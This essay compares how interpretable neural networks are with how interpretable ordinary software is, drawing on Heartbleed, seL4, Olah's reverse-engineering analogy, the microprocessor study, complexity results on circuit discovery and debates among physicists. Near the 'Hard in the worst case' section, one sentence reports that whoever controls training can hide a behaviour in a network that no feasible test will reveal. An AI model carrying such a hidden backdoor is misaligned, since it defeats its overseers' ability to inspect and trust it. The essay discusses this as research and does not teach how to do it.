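More and more code has no human author in that sense. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers who described a shift from writing code to supervising what an AI system wrote. One summed up the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) concludes that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, separated programmers' performance on existing code from their understanding of it. AI-written code can test the argument, because it has names and modules but no person ever had the reasons for its lines in mind. If newcomers find it as easy to read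 as code that people wrote, design matters less than its defenders suppose.

### Heartbleed and seL4

OpenSSL is a free code library that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 its developers added a "heartbeat" that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The sender transmits a short text and states its length, and the receiver sends the text back. The new code copied as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking how many had arrived. Someone who sent a single byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 would receive that byte and nearly 64,000 more from adjacent server memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. A second developer had reviewed the code before it was added, and anyone could read it, but the fault, known as Heartbleed, remained for more than two years, until researchers announced it in April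 2014.

Heartbleed is good evidence that people do not understand all the software they depend on, but much weaker evidence that they can't. Once they knew where to look, competent programmers could see the mistake within minutes and work out exactly which messages would exploit it. The fix was a few lines of code that compare a message's stated length with its real length and discard the message if the two differ. Programmers could see why this would work for every message. By contrast, when the researchers at Transluce suppressed Llama's activations for dates and Bible verses, they could only observe that the model now answered correctly on the questions they tried.

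The strongest example of understood software is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls memory and shares the processor among programs). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires for every possible input. A computer checked the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools, and while doing it the team found more than a hundred faults in the code. The proof rules out, among other errors, copying beyond the end of a piece of memory, which was the mistake in OpenSSL. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code are correct.

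No language model comes with anything like seL4's proof, but seL4 isn't typical software. Its designers kept it small and planned for the proof from the beginning, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and no such proof.

They could also write down what a kernel should do. Nobody can write an exact specification of a good news summary, so someone who wanted to prove that a language model writes good summaries would have no statement to prove. A news-summarising program written by hand in C would face the same obstacle, so the model's weights are not the cause.

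### What a label is worth

John Wentworth (2022), who works on AI alignment, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that names help the reader of a program less than they seem to. He was writing about models built from logic, probability or causal relations, which people often recommend as readable alternatives to neural networks. His example was a diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

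The labels in the diagram play no part in the mathematics, though they make it look self-explanatory. With different labels, the same structure could describe how the season affects a person's room temperature and exercise, how those two affect sleep, and how sleep affects productivity the next day. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the model will compute exactly what it did before, but a reader will no longer be able to tell what it represents. For Wentworth, interpretability means working out what a model's internal quantities correspond to in the world. Labelling a node "tree" does not establish that it responds to trees, and checking whether it does would be as hard as it is for a neuron.

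In the discussion under his post, he extended the argument to large programs that people write by hand. He wrote that their variables also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs can be seen as examples of this. Heartbleed fits this description fairly well, because the variable called "payload" in OpenSSL's code held only the length that the sender claimed for the payload.

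One commenter agreed with the point but thought the title too strong. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, deep learning is obviously less interpretable. But if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, nobody can interpret either. The commenter proposed a humbler title, that systems built on logic and probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

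Others replied that engineers can make labels true. In a hand-built model of the pavement, the value for "season" may come from a calendar and the value for "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, so anyone who doubts the name can check the source. Training tends to break these connections. If the sensor sometimes fails, a network may learn to infer from several other inputs whether the sprinkler is on, which makes the network more reliable but harder to trace. This reply deserves more weight than Wentworth gave it, because people reading a hand-built model rely on where a value comes from as well as on its name. The reply is weaker for a concept like "tree", which no sensor measures.

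Another reply was that people who use a huge unlabelled diagram for probabilistic inference know the procedure from the start, whereas researchers would make enormous progress if they discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known procedure on such a diagram. Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted part of it. He also granted that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much more severe when a system is trained than when a person writes it. He thereby gave up his title's claim for any comparison between a hand-written model and a trained one. His remaining point is that a large model learned from data won't become readable merely because its parts are probabilities.

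KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had made a related point about linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the first spam filter did. With thousands or millions of overlapping inputs, the weights can mislead, even though every input has a name. People consider these models readable because each weight seems to show how much its input counts. But if the words "free" and "offer" always appear together, weights of 3 and −1 give every message the same score as weights of 1 and 1, and a reader would conclude from the first pair that "offer" is a sign of honest mail. The article concludes only that, for data of this kind, it is not clear that deep networks are less interpretable than linear models.

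### A network as a compiled program

Ordinary software usually loses its variable names when a compiler turns the programmer's text into a binary, a long list of numerical instructions. Reverse engineers, who study computer viruses or old programs without the original text, have to work out what everything means from the binary. Olah proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that researchers who study neural networks face almost the same task.

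Nobody could understand an image network by going through its possible inputs, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but people understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's weights are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah notes that people can often eventually understand a compiled operating system, which is also very large.

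In his scheme the weights correspond to the binary and the architecture to the processor that runs it. A weight, like an instruction, is meaningless to people who don't know what the values it works on represent. But a program has branches, so a payroll system working out the pay for a 38-hour week may never reach the overtime code, and a reverse engineer can ignore that code for the moment. In a standard network every weight takes part in every calculation, although many large models now send each word through only some of their weights. A trained network also has no original text to recover. A binary began as text that a person wrote and a compiler translated by known rules, so reverse engineers know to look for loops, error messages and familiar library routines.

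The activations correspond to the computer's memory, which is also a long list of changing numbers. People make sense of memory by dividing it into variables they can think about separately. This is easier because most bytes hold one thing, which is convenient for programmers and efficient for processors. Olah thinks something similar often happens in networks. The step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons instead of spreading across many. He calls this a privileged basis.

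Features, finally, correspond to variables, and here the comparison is weakest. Many neurons are polysemantic, which Olah calls a really tricky problem. Programmers also sometimes pack several things into one place, such as eight yes-or-no settings in a byte, but anyone who knows the scheme can read each setting exactly and change it without disturbing the others. Overlapping directions don't allow this. Suppose three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When a researcher measures the activations along one feature's direction, each of the other two features subtracts half its own strength from the result. If only two features are active, both fully, each appears at half strength, and someone who measures only one direction can't tell this from a single feature that is half active.

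A programming language also defines exactly what a variable is, whereas Olah admits that it is surprisingly hard to give a satisfying definition of a feature. He prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be divided, or perhaps as whatever the network would dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Both definitions assume that such units exist. His comparison is therefore a reason for optimism only if activations can be divided into parts that make sense separately. Olah says this himself, and argues that finding these parts is the central task. Even then, he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

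### Modules, and the chip that ran Donkey Kong

Olah thinks variables do more than modules to keep software comprehensible, though programmers often consider modules the most important. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to follow, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables "seems terrifying". If researchers could find clean features in a network, each weight would connect one feature to another, and they could study the network one weight at a time, a finer division than any module.

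A well-known experiment suggests that modules may be of little help to people who do not already know the design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A small team designed the chip over a few years, and engineers understand it at every level. Its registers hold numbers, and its arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games in a simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal, and simulated the first ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

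Neuroscientists learn about a brain area by observing what an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors, since the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and the result is unlikely to hold for other games.

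Other methods did no better. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the five that the researchers show had no direct connection with brightness. Regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical technique for finding which regions influence which correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, they recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but learned little from either about how the chip processes information.

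Since engineers understand the 6502 completely, the failure must lie in the methods. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that he and Kording wanted to show the deficiencies in the "understanding" that current techniques extract from very large datasets. They concluded that neuroscientists could understand the chip but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They thought the most obvious help would have been better theories, because people who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. They also admitted that the damage experiments would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

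The failure of present methods to explain networks does not show that networks are incomprehensible, since the same reasoning would have made the 6502 incomprehensible. Nor does failing to find modules in a network show that it has none. But the experiment also gives reason to doubt reported successes. The methods produced plausible findings that were wrong, and Jonas and Kording recognised the errors only because they already knew how the chip worked. Researchers who disable neurons in a language model have no design to check their findings against.

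A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that the chip was an unfair test. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that people who design transistors don't have to think about video games and a game can run on different hardware. As a result, there is little reason for any transistor to correspond to anything on the screen. Training adjusts all the parts of a network together towards one result, and the essay suggests that this leads the parts to track things in the world. That would explain why the same techniques find many more interpretable units in networks than they did in the chip. It would also mean that modules, which help people who have the design, hinder people who don't. The author offers this as a guess, and grants that people clearly understand a microprocessor much better than a language model.

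The guess may well be right, but the comparison behind it mixes two levels, because a transistor is a piece of hardware and a neuron isn't. Language models also run on chips with billions of transistors, and nobody expects a single transistor to respond to a particular topic, such as Bible verses. In Olah's scheme a neuron corresponds to a location in memory, and locations in memory are often easy to interpret. For example, people who cheat at video games can find where the number of lives is stored, without knowing anything about the game's design, by searching memory for a number that falls by one whenever they lose a life. At least part of the difference between the chip and the networks may therefore come from the level the researchers chose to study.

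### Would any capable system be easier to read?

People who believe that networks lack everything that makes programs readable often want developers to build AI out of something else. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that there may be nothing better to build it from. The title plays on a phrase that Yudkowsky and others use for the large blocks of numbers inside trained models.

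1a3orn first points out that all clever animals have brains made of enormous numbers of simple connected units. Programmers also spent decades building specialised systems to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and within a few years neural networks that a student could put together outperformed those systems. 1a3orn takes this as evidence, though not proof, that intelligence needs such units, and asks those who disagree to make a prediction.

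Among systems of this type, networks built from matrices are the easiest to study. Their layers compute in step, and anyone can copy the file and read every weight. In a network closer to biology, the units would fire at their own times, and a researcher would have trouble following the order of events. If the weights existed only as physical properties of an analogue device, just reading them could be a huge task.

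The essay's boldest claim is that the difficulty comes almost entirely from what a model learns rather than from its being a network. Language can describe anything that exists, might exist or could not exist. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 must somehow represent all of this, so 1a3orn expects any such model to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

If that is true, the usual comparison between software and networks mixes differences between tasks with differences between kinds of program. People write programs for tasks they can specify, such as payroll, and train networks for many of the tasks they can't. A payroll system and a chatbot, for example, differ in both ways. To separate the two, one would need to compare a program and a network that do the same job.

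The transformers that find the largest of four numbers are a small case of that kind. A programmer can do this perfectly in one line of code that a beginner can read. Researchers needed a long study to understand the trained networks, which still make occasional mistakes. Since the task is trivial, the extra difficulty must come from how training solved it, so the subject matter is not always to blame. This doesn't refute 1a3orn, whose claim is about tasks as broad as predicting all human text, for which nobody has a readable program to compare. But breadth alone doesn't make something unreadable either. An encyclopaedia can't hold a conversation, but it covers a large part of what people write about and has an index.

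Developers could also try to train networks that are easier to read, for example by rewarding a network for keeping most of its connections at zero or having it search for solutions that look like ordinary code. A commenter on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* thinks that weak pressure in this direction leaves the network about as messy as before, while strong pressure severely impairs it. The commenter estimates that training with useful levels of sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, but accepts that someone may find a workable setting in between. Others would divide the system into modules by keeping the matrices but joining them through a few narrow connections that people design. 1a3orn supports such work but doubts that it can go very far.

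At the end of the essay, 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, calls them inscrutable and recommends studying the sky some other way. Johannes Kepler used those tables to find his laws. 1a3orn's point is that inscrutability belongs to the observer and not to the stars, which agrees with Humphreys's definition of opacity as a relation between a process and a person. But 1a3orn chose an example that had already turned out well. An observer in 1600 could also have filled tables with the daily weather, and nobody would have found three short laws in them. Nobody yet knows whether the weights of a large model are more like the planetary tables or the weather tables.

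## Whether a short explanation exists, can be found and can be grasped

Kepler's laws could replace Tycho Brahe's tables because the planets' positions had a short description, Kepler found it after years of calculation, and other astronomers could follow it. Each of these conditions might fail for a large neural network. Its weights may have no description much shorter than themselves, they may have one that nobody can find in a reasonable time, or someone may find one that no human can follow. Writers who call networks impossible to understand tend to switch between these claims without saying so. All three could also be true of ordinary software, and an argument that applies equally to both gives no reason to think that networks are harder to understand.

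### Go, noughts and crosses, and balloons

A string of digits is compressible if it has a description shorter than itself. For example, "write 12 half a million times" describes a string of a million digits. To make the idea exact, mathematicians count only computer programs as descriptions and measure the length of the shortest program that prints the string. Few strings can be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

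Training shapes a network's weights, so they are not a random string, but it is unclear how far they could be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that the weights could not be compressed much if the network can do what people do. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ even if one counts only reasonably likely ones. Nobody knows a short rule for judging a position in Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, mostly without success, because however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter a good deal.

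The number of possible games adds little to this argument. A list of a million different numbers can be arranged in more than 10^5,000,000 ways, far more than the number of likely games of Go, yet insertion sort can sort any of them with a few lines of code. People's failed attempts to find short rules are better evidence. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to compress networks that recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the time, researchers could not readily compress such networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the compressed versions.

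Their explanation is that the world can't be compressed into a short description. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle would let someone work out that the song exists from what balloons are made of. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. If they know only a hundred bytes about each, a deliberately low guess, that comes to three million bytes, or about a thousand printed pages.

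Lillicrap and Kording's argument is convincing about facts, but a thousand pages of facts can be as easy to understand as a telephone directory. People want to know how a language model retrieves a fact and combines it with others, and that procedure could be short even though the list of facts is long. Ordinary software often works this way. A payroll system contains tax bands, pension rules and exceptions that a parliament passed one at a time. Nobody could derive them from a principle, so programmers keep them in tables and write a fairly short piece of code to apply them. Training might mix the facts and the procedure so thoroughly that nobody can separate them, but the argument doesn't establish this, since it concerns only the total amount of information.

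Lillicrap and Kording also set a high standard for a useful description, requiring that it let someone write a powerful network directly, without training. By that standard botanists don't understand tomatoes, since none of them could build one. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rougher description might help with prediction, and that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

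### Why the training recipe is not the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording say that an image network can be defined and trained in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. They recommend studying networks at this level because someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule can change them and build something new. These three things might therefore seem to be the short explanation people are looking for.

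The recipe for an image network is short only if we leave out the training photographs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, needed no such data because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. A few pages of code, the rules of the game and the random numbers used in training therefore determine all of its millions of weights, so the weights are extremely compressible in the mathematical sense. Perfect play in Go is also extremely compressible. A page of code could try every continuation to the end and always pick the best move, although no computer could finish calculating the first one.

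These descriptions are short, which is all that compressibility requires. An explanation must also be quick to use, and getting from these descriptions to any particular fact takes an enormous amount of computation. A chess player who asks why AlphaZero gave up a bishop will find nothing about that choice in the training code. The training code also can't explain differences between networks that share it. Gross and colleagues trained their 151 small transformers in the same way from different random starts, so if one makes a mistake that another avoids, their shared code can't be the reason.

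No one will prove that a large network has no short description in the mathematicians' sense. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms there is some length L such that the axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular string's shortest description is longer than L. The weights of a large model run to billions of bits, far beyond any such limit that matters in practice. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for proofs that some trained networks are impossible to understand, but such proofs would have to concern descriptions people can use quickly. Chaitin's limit also applies to the compiled binary of a web browser, so networks and ordinary software differ in whether a short explanation exists mainly because people give them different tasks.

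### What no tool can check about every program

No tool can read every program and correctly report whether it will ever print the word "refund". If such a tool existed, we could use it to find out whether any program will finish or run for ever. We would remove the program's printing instructions, add a line at the end that prints "refund", and give the result to the tool. The new program prints the word exactly when the original finishes, so the tool's report would tell us whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

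The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

Rice's theorem applies to programs in any ordinary programming language, because they can loop without limit. A single pass through Llama can't loop, because the calculation ends after 32 layers. Since the model accepts only a finite number of inputs, someone with unlimited time could check any property of that pass by trying them all. The theorem becomes relevant again if a language model can write itself notes and reread them without limit, since the whole system can then run for ever. But citing the theorem to show that networks are harder to understand than ordinary software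 is backwards, because it applies to ordinary programs and not to a single pass through a model like Llama.

Working programmers rarely worry about Rice's theorem. It rules out a tool that works for every program, whereas the seL4 proof covers one program, which its designers wrote with a proof in mind.

### Looking for a circuit

Researchers who want to explain one behaviour of a network often look for the circuit responsible for it. Each neuron is either in the circuit or not, so a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ candidate circuits. With ten neurons there are 1,024, which a computer that tests a billion candidates a second would finish almost instantly. Sixty neurons would take it about 37 years, and seventy about 37,000. The larger spam filter, with its 500 middle units, has more than 10¹⁵⁰ candidates.

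A search through this many candidates can still be easy if a clever method skips nearly all of them, as sorting methods do with the possible orderings of a list. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output by itself, either for one particular input or for every possible input. They showed that a method that always skips enough candidates to make this search easy is very unlikely to exist.

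Their proof uses an old puzzle in which you are given a list of party guests and who knows whom, and must decide whether some group of k guests all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network contains a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. With 100 guests and 900 pairs who know each other, the network has 1,002 neurons, and it contains a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons if and only if four guests all know one another. A fast general method for finding the smallest sufficient circuits would therefore also give a fast way to solve the party puzzle and thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades.

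*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) extended the analysis to many of the things researchers look for. A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For NP-complete problems, people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no method that always finds one quickly. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

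| What the researcher looks for | For one input or a given set of inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that carries an output over when someone copies its activations into other runs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
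| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be indispensable | Tractable | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Tractable | Unknown |

The class Σ₂ᵖ in the top row contains problems that most computer scientists believe are harder still. To confirm that a circuit matches the network on every input, a researcher has to rule out any input on which they differ, so even checking a correct answer may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that work well on a test set often fail on other inputs. The theorems concern multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers like the spam filter's. Transformers contain such layers too.

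Even small circuits can be hard to find. The same computer could test every set of five neurons out of 500, about 255 billion sets, in about four minutes, but testing every set of ten would take nearly 8,000 years. The search time grows roughly as the number of neurons in the network raised to the power of the circuit's size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no method can keep the circuit's size out of that exponent in general, even for shallow networks.

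Even approximate answers are hard to find, in the senses they examined. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms by using more computing time. They also ruled out fast methods that are right on all but a few inputs or right with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast. Like the other results, these depend on conjectures that nobody has proved but nearly everyone in the field accepts.

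The tractable circuit problem in the table has a more modest goal, which is to find a circuit that produces the behaviour and includes at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, which must happen at some point if the whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. The circuit just before the last removal is sufficient, and it needs the neuron that was removed. For 500 neurons this takes at most 500 tests, but the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a widely used automatic method works in much this way, removing a component whenever this has little effect on behaviour. They suggest that this is why the method often finds something interesting but rarely finds the smallest circuit.

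### Hard in the worst case

The hardness results concern methods that must work for every network, including networks built specifically to encode a hard problem, which training doesn't produce. Trained networks could have some regularity that makes their circuits much easier to find. Factory schedulers, for example, solve large NP-complete problems every day because real schedules are seldom as hard as the worst cases. Since finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, a researcher can also translate the problem into a logical formula and use existing programs that solve such formulas well.

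Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have helpful structure of this kind, but think the available evidence suggests they don't. They cite experiments in which different methods found different circuits for the same behaviour, or circuits that didn't reproduce it faithfully. These results are some evidence against the methods tried so far, but weaker evidence about the networks, since the same failures would occur if helpful structure existed and nobody had yet learned to use it. Whether or not such structure exists, their earlier paper showed that being able to read and change every weight doesn't by itself make even basic questions about a network easy to answer, though people often assume it does.

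Results like these hold for ordinary software too. A programmer tracing a fault may want the smallest part of the program that produces the faulty value, but no algorithm, however long it runs, can find that part for every program. Programmers manage because they settle for larger parts, and because whoever wrote the program usually organized it so that others could follow it. Neural networks and ordinary software therefore differ here in the typical case, which a theorem about the worst case can't measure.

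Someone can also make a network hard to understand on purpose. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever controls the training of certain kinds of network can hide a behaviour that no feasible test will reveal.

### When there is no shortcut

Dean Ball, the policy writer who accepted the slogan about grown models, gives another reason for pessimism in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He describes networks as emergent orders, meaning systems that come from human action without human design. He learned the term from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. Such orders arise from a long search for whatever works, and Ball thinks this nearly always makes them inscrutable. He explains why with computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A system is computationally irreducible if predicting what it will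 do takes at least as much computation as running it.

Cellular automata show what this means. Imagine a row of cells with one black cell in the middle and the rest white. In an automaton called Rule 90, a cell in the next row is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This one has a shortcut. The black cells in any row correspond to the odd numbers in a row of Pascal's triangle, so someone can find the millionth row without working out the rows before it. Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated:

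new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Here OR gives black if at least one of the two cells was black, and XOR gives black if exactly one of its two terms is black. The column of cells below Rule 30's starting cell looks random. Nobody has found a substantially quicker way to get the millionth cell of that column than to compute the rows above it, and nobody has proved that no such way exists.

Ball quotes Wolfram's view that machine learning finds irreducible processes that happen to work but have no "global human-level explanation". On this view, forcing a network to be understandable would keep it from using such processes and so make it less capable. Ball infers that if Wolfram is right, people may have to accept a trade-off between understanding and power. Ball was writing partly in response to a US Senate document that raised the possibility of requiring explanations from AI systems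 in high-risk uses.

A computation can be understood even when it has no shortcut. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of numbers provably needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons for some lists of a million numbers, yet students can understand why a sorting method works without following its comparisons. Even Rule 30 can be partly explained, since its formula shows that the black cells spread outwards by exactly one cell on each side in every row.

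The prediction problem is in one way less serious for a network than Ball makes it sound. A pass through Llama takes a few seconds at most, so people who want to know what the model will do with a particular request can run it. They want an explanation to learn what it will do with requests they haven't tried. That requires general statements, and many of these can be true and easy to prove even when the system is irreducible in its details.

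Wolfram may still be right that training sometimes finds mechanisms with no useful summary. How often this happens is an empirical question. Yip and colleagues found that the networks they trained to add numbers were approximating an integral that a mathematician can write on one line, even though the training didn't require a readable solution. Irreducibility also doesn't make neural networks harder to understand than ordinary software, because ordinary programs such as Rule 30 can be irreducible too.

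Ball ends by claiming that intelligent things are "inherently unpredictable" and need the freedom to be unpredictable. He suggests this may be a natural law but doesn't argue for it. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. He concludes that laws demanding perfect explanations of networks won't age well. That conclusion doesn't depend on his theory, since it would also apply to laws demanding perfect explanations of ordinary software such as the Linux kernel.

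He has a better argument in a passage he quotes from Olah, who worries that most of a network's features may be extremely rare and that researchers may never be able to resolve those rarer than some level. Olah compares them to dark matter. If a feature becomes active once in ten billion words, a researcher who records the network's activations over a billion words has only about one chance in ten of seeing it. In ordinary software, a reader can find the code for the 29th of February on any day of the year, though they may overlook it, as reviewers overlooked Heartbleed. This difference doesn't depend on anybody's view of complexity, and it would disappear only if researchers learned to find features by reading the weights.

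### The top quark and the limits of human concepts

Humans might not be able to understand a short description even after it has been found. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, expects this to become normal and sees no reason to regret it. He thinks the wish to understand machines in our own terms reflects an anthropocentric bias, like the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

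Schwartz's main example comes from particle physics. The top quark decays almost immediately, so physicists recognise it by the spray of other particles it leaves behind. Traditionally, they look in the spray for features that theory predicts, such as evidence of a W boson. They can also train a neural network on simulated collisions without giving it any of this theory, and the network does significantly better. Physicists have tried to explain this by examining the network's internal representations, fitting formulas to its output and measuring how much each input matters. They can extract a handful of quantities they recognise, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks that what these quantities leave out is the key to the network's power, and that it will grow.

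He also suggests that machines may have concepts we could never learn. Physicists value symmetry because it makes the world simpler to understand. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity, so a machine might have little use for symmetry and might rely on something more powerful that we can't appreciate. We don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, he writes, so we shouldn't expect machines to be able to explain everything to us.

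The network in the top-quark example does have an advantage over the physicists, but that advantage needn't come from concepts people can't grasp. A spam filter that weighs ten thousand words will beat a rule that uses the best five, because it also uses thousands of weak clues, each of them an ordinary word. Lillicrap and Kording describe Go similarly, as a game with a long tail of rules that each add a little. If the network's advantage comes from many small corrections, people could understand any of them but wouldn't have the patience to go through them all. We can't tell from Schwartz's example whether the advantage arises this way or from a single important idea that people can't grasp, which is the possibility he has in mind.

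Schwartz also mentions Feynman diagrams and other notation that physicists invented to help themselves think. This counts somewhat against his argument, because it means that what people can grasp isn't fixed by their biology. People, unlike cats, can invent new notation, and a calculation that no one could follow in the old notation may become routine in the new one.

Ordinary software can also produce results that people fail to grasp. Chess programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, using programs that work backwards from checkmate. Nobody trained these programs, their code is readable, and the method can be explained in a few minutes. But some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and strong players who go through them can't say what most of the moves are for.

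### Must understanding be transferable?

Schwartz was replying to the physicist Mario Krenn and his co-authors, who had argued in the same issue of the journal that a machine that understands something should be able to transfer that understanding to a human. Their idea resembles a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a scientific concept unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz objects that a child and a Nobel laureate have practically the same brain by the standards of evolution, so the fact that one can explain a concept to the other is little evidence that minds that differ far more could do the same.

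The two sides are partly answering different questions. Krenn's criterion concerns when we should say a machine understands something, while Schwartz asks how much of what it has learned people could ever understand. A network that identifies top quarks but can't teach anyone how to do it would fail Krenn's test, and it would also be what Schwartz predicts. They disagree more sharply about whether physicists should accept this. According to 72news.ru, a Russian news site that summarised an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls that unacceptable, because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes for tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, and thinks neural networks may turn out to be those tools.

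Anna Golubeva, who had gone into AI research because networks were hard to interpret, wrote in *On interpretability in AI* (2022) that she "maximally" disagreed with Schwartz. Her first objection is practical. Developers trained a network to classify X-ray images from one laboratory, and it did badly on images from another because it relied largely on the markers that laboratories put in the margins. After the developers corrected this, its accuracy still varied with the imaging device and with the patient's age and ethnicity. Some of what such a network has learned is wrong, so a doctor can't simply admire it for detecting more than people can.

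Schwartz supports his forecast by comparing the number of weights in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains. He calculated that models were growing about tenfold a year and so would pass human beings before the end of the decade. Golubeva doubts that weights and synapses are comparable, and points out that a network's abilities depend on its data as well as its size. These objections weaken his timetable more than his conclusion, since machines could exceed human abilities without resembling brains.

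Schwartz asks why we should expect machines to explain things to us, and Golubeva answers, "Because we build these machines." She means that engineers choose what to build. She is not claiming that makers understand what they make, which would be a poor reply because nobody designs a network's internal mechanisms. Developers can train a network to communicate better, or discard it and try another kind, whereas nobody can redesign a cat so that it learns calculus. Her reply shows that Schwartz can't simply treat the gap as a fact of nature. Whether engineers can close it remains an open question, as she more or less concedes by saying that there are limits to what machines can do.

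### Four grandmasters and a machine teacher

Chess allows a direct test of whether people can learn something that a machine discovered by itself. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found in 2018 that popular methods of interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. According to 72news.ru, she then gave up trying to describe a whole network and decided to teach people at least part of what it had learned. She drew on the idea from educational research that pupils learn best from material just beyond what they can do alone.

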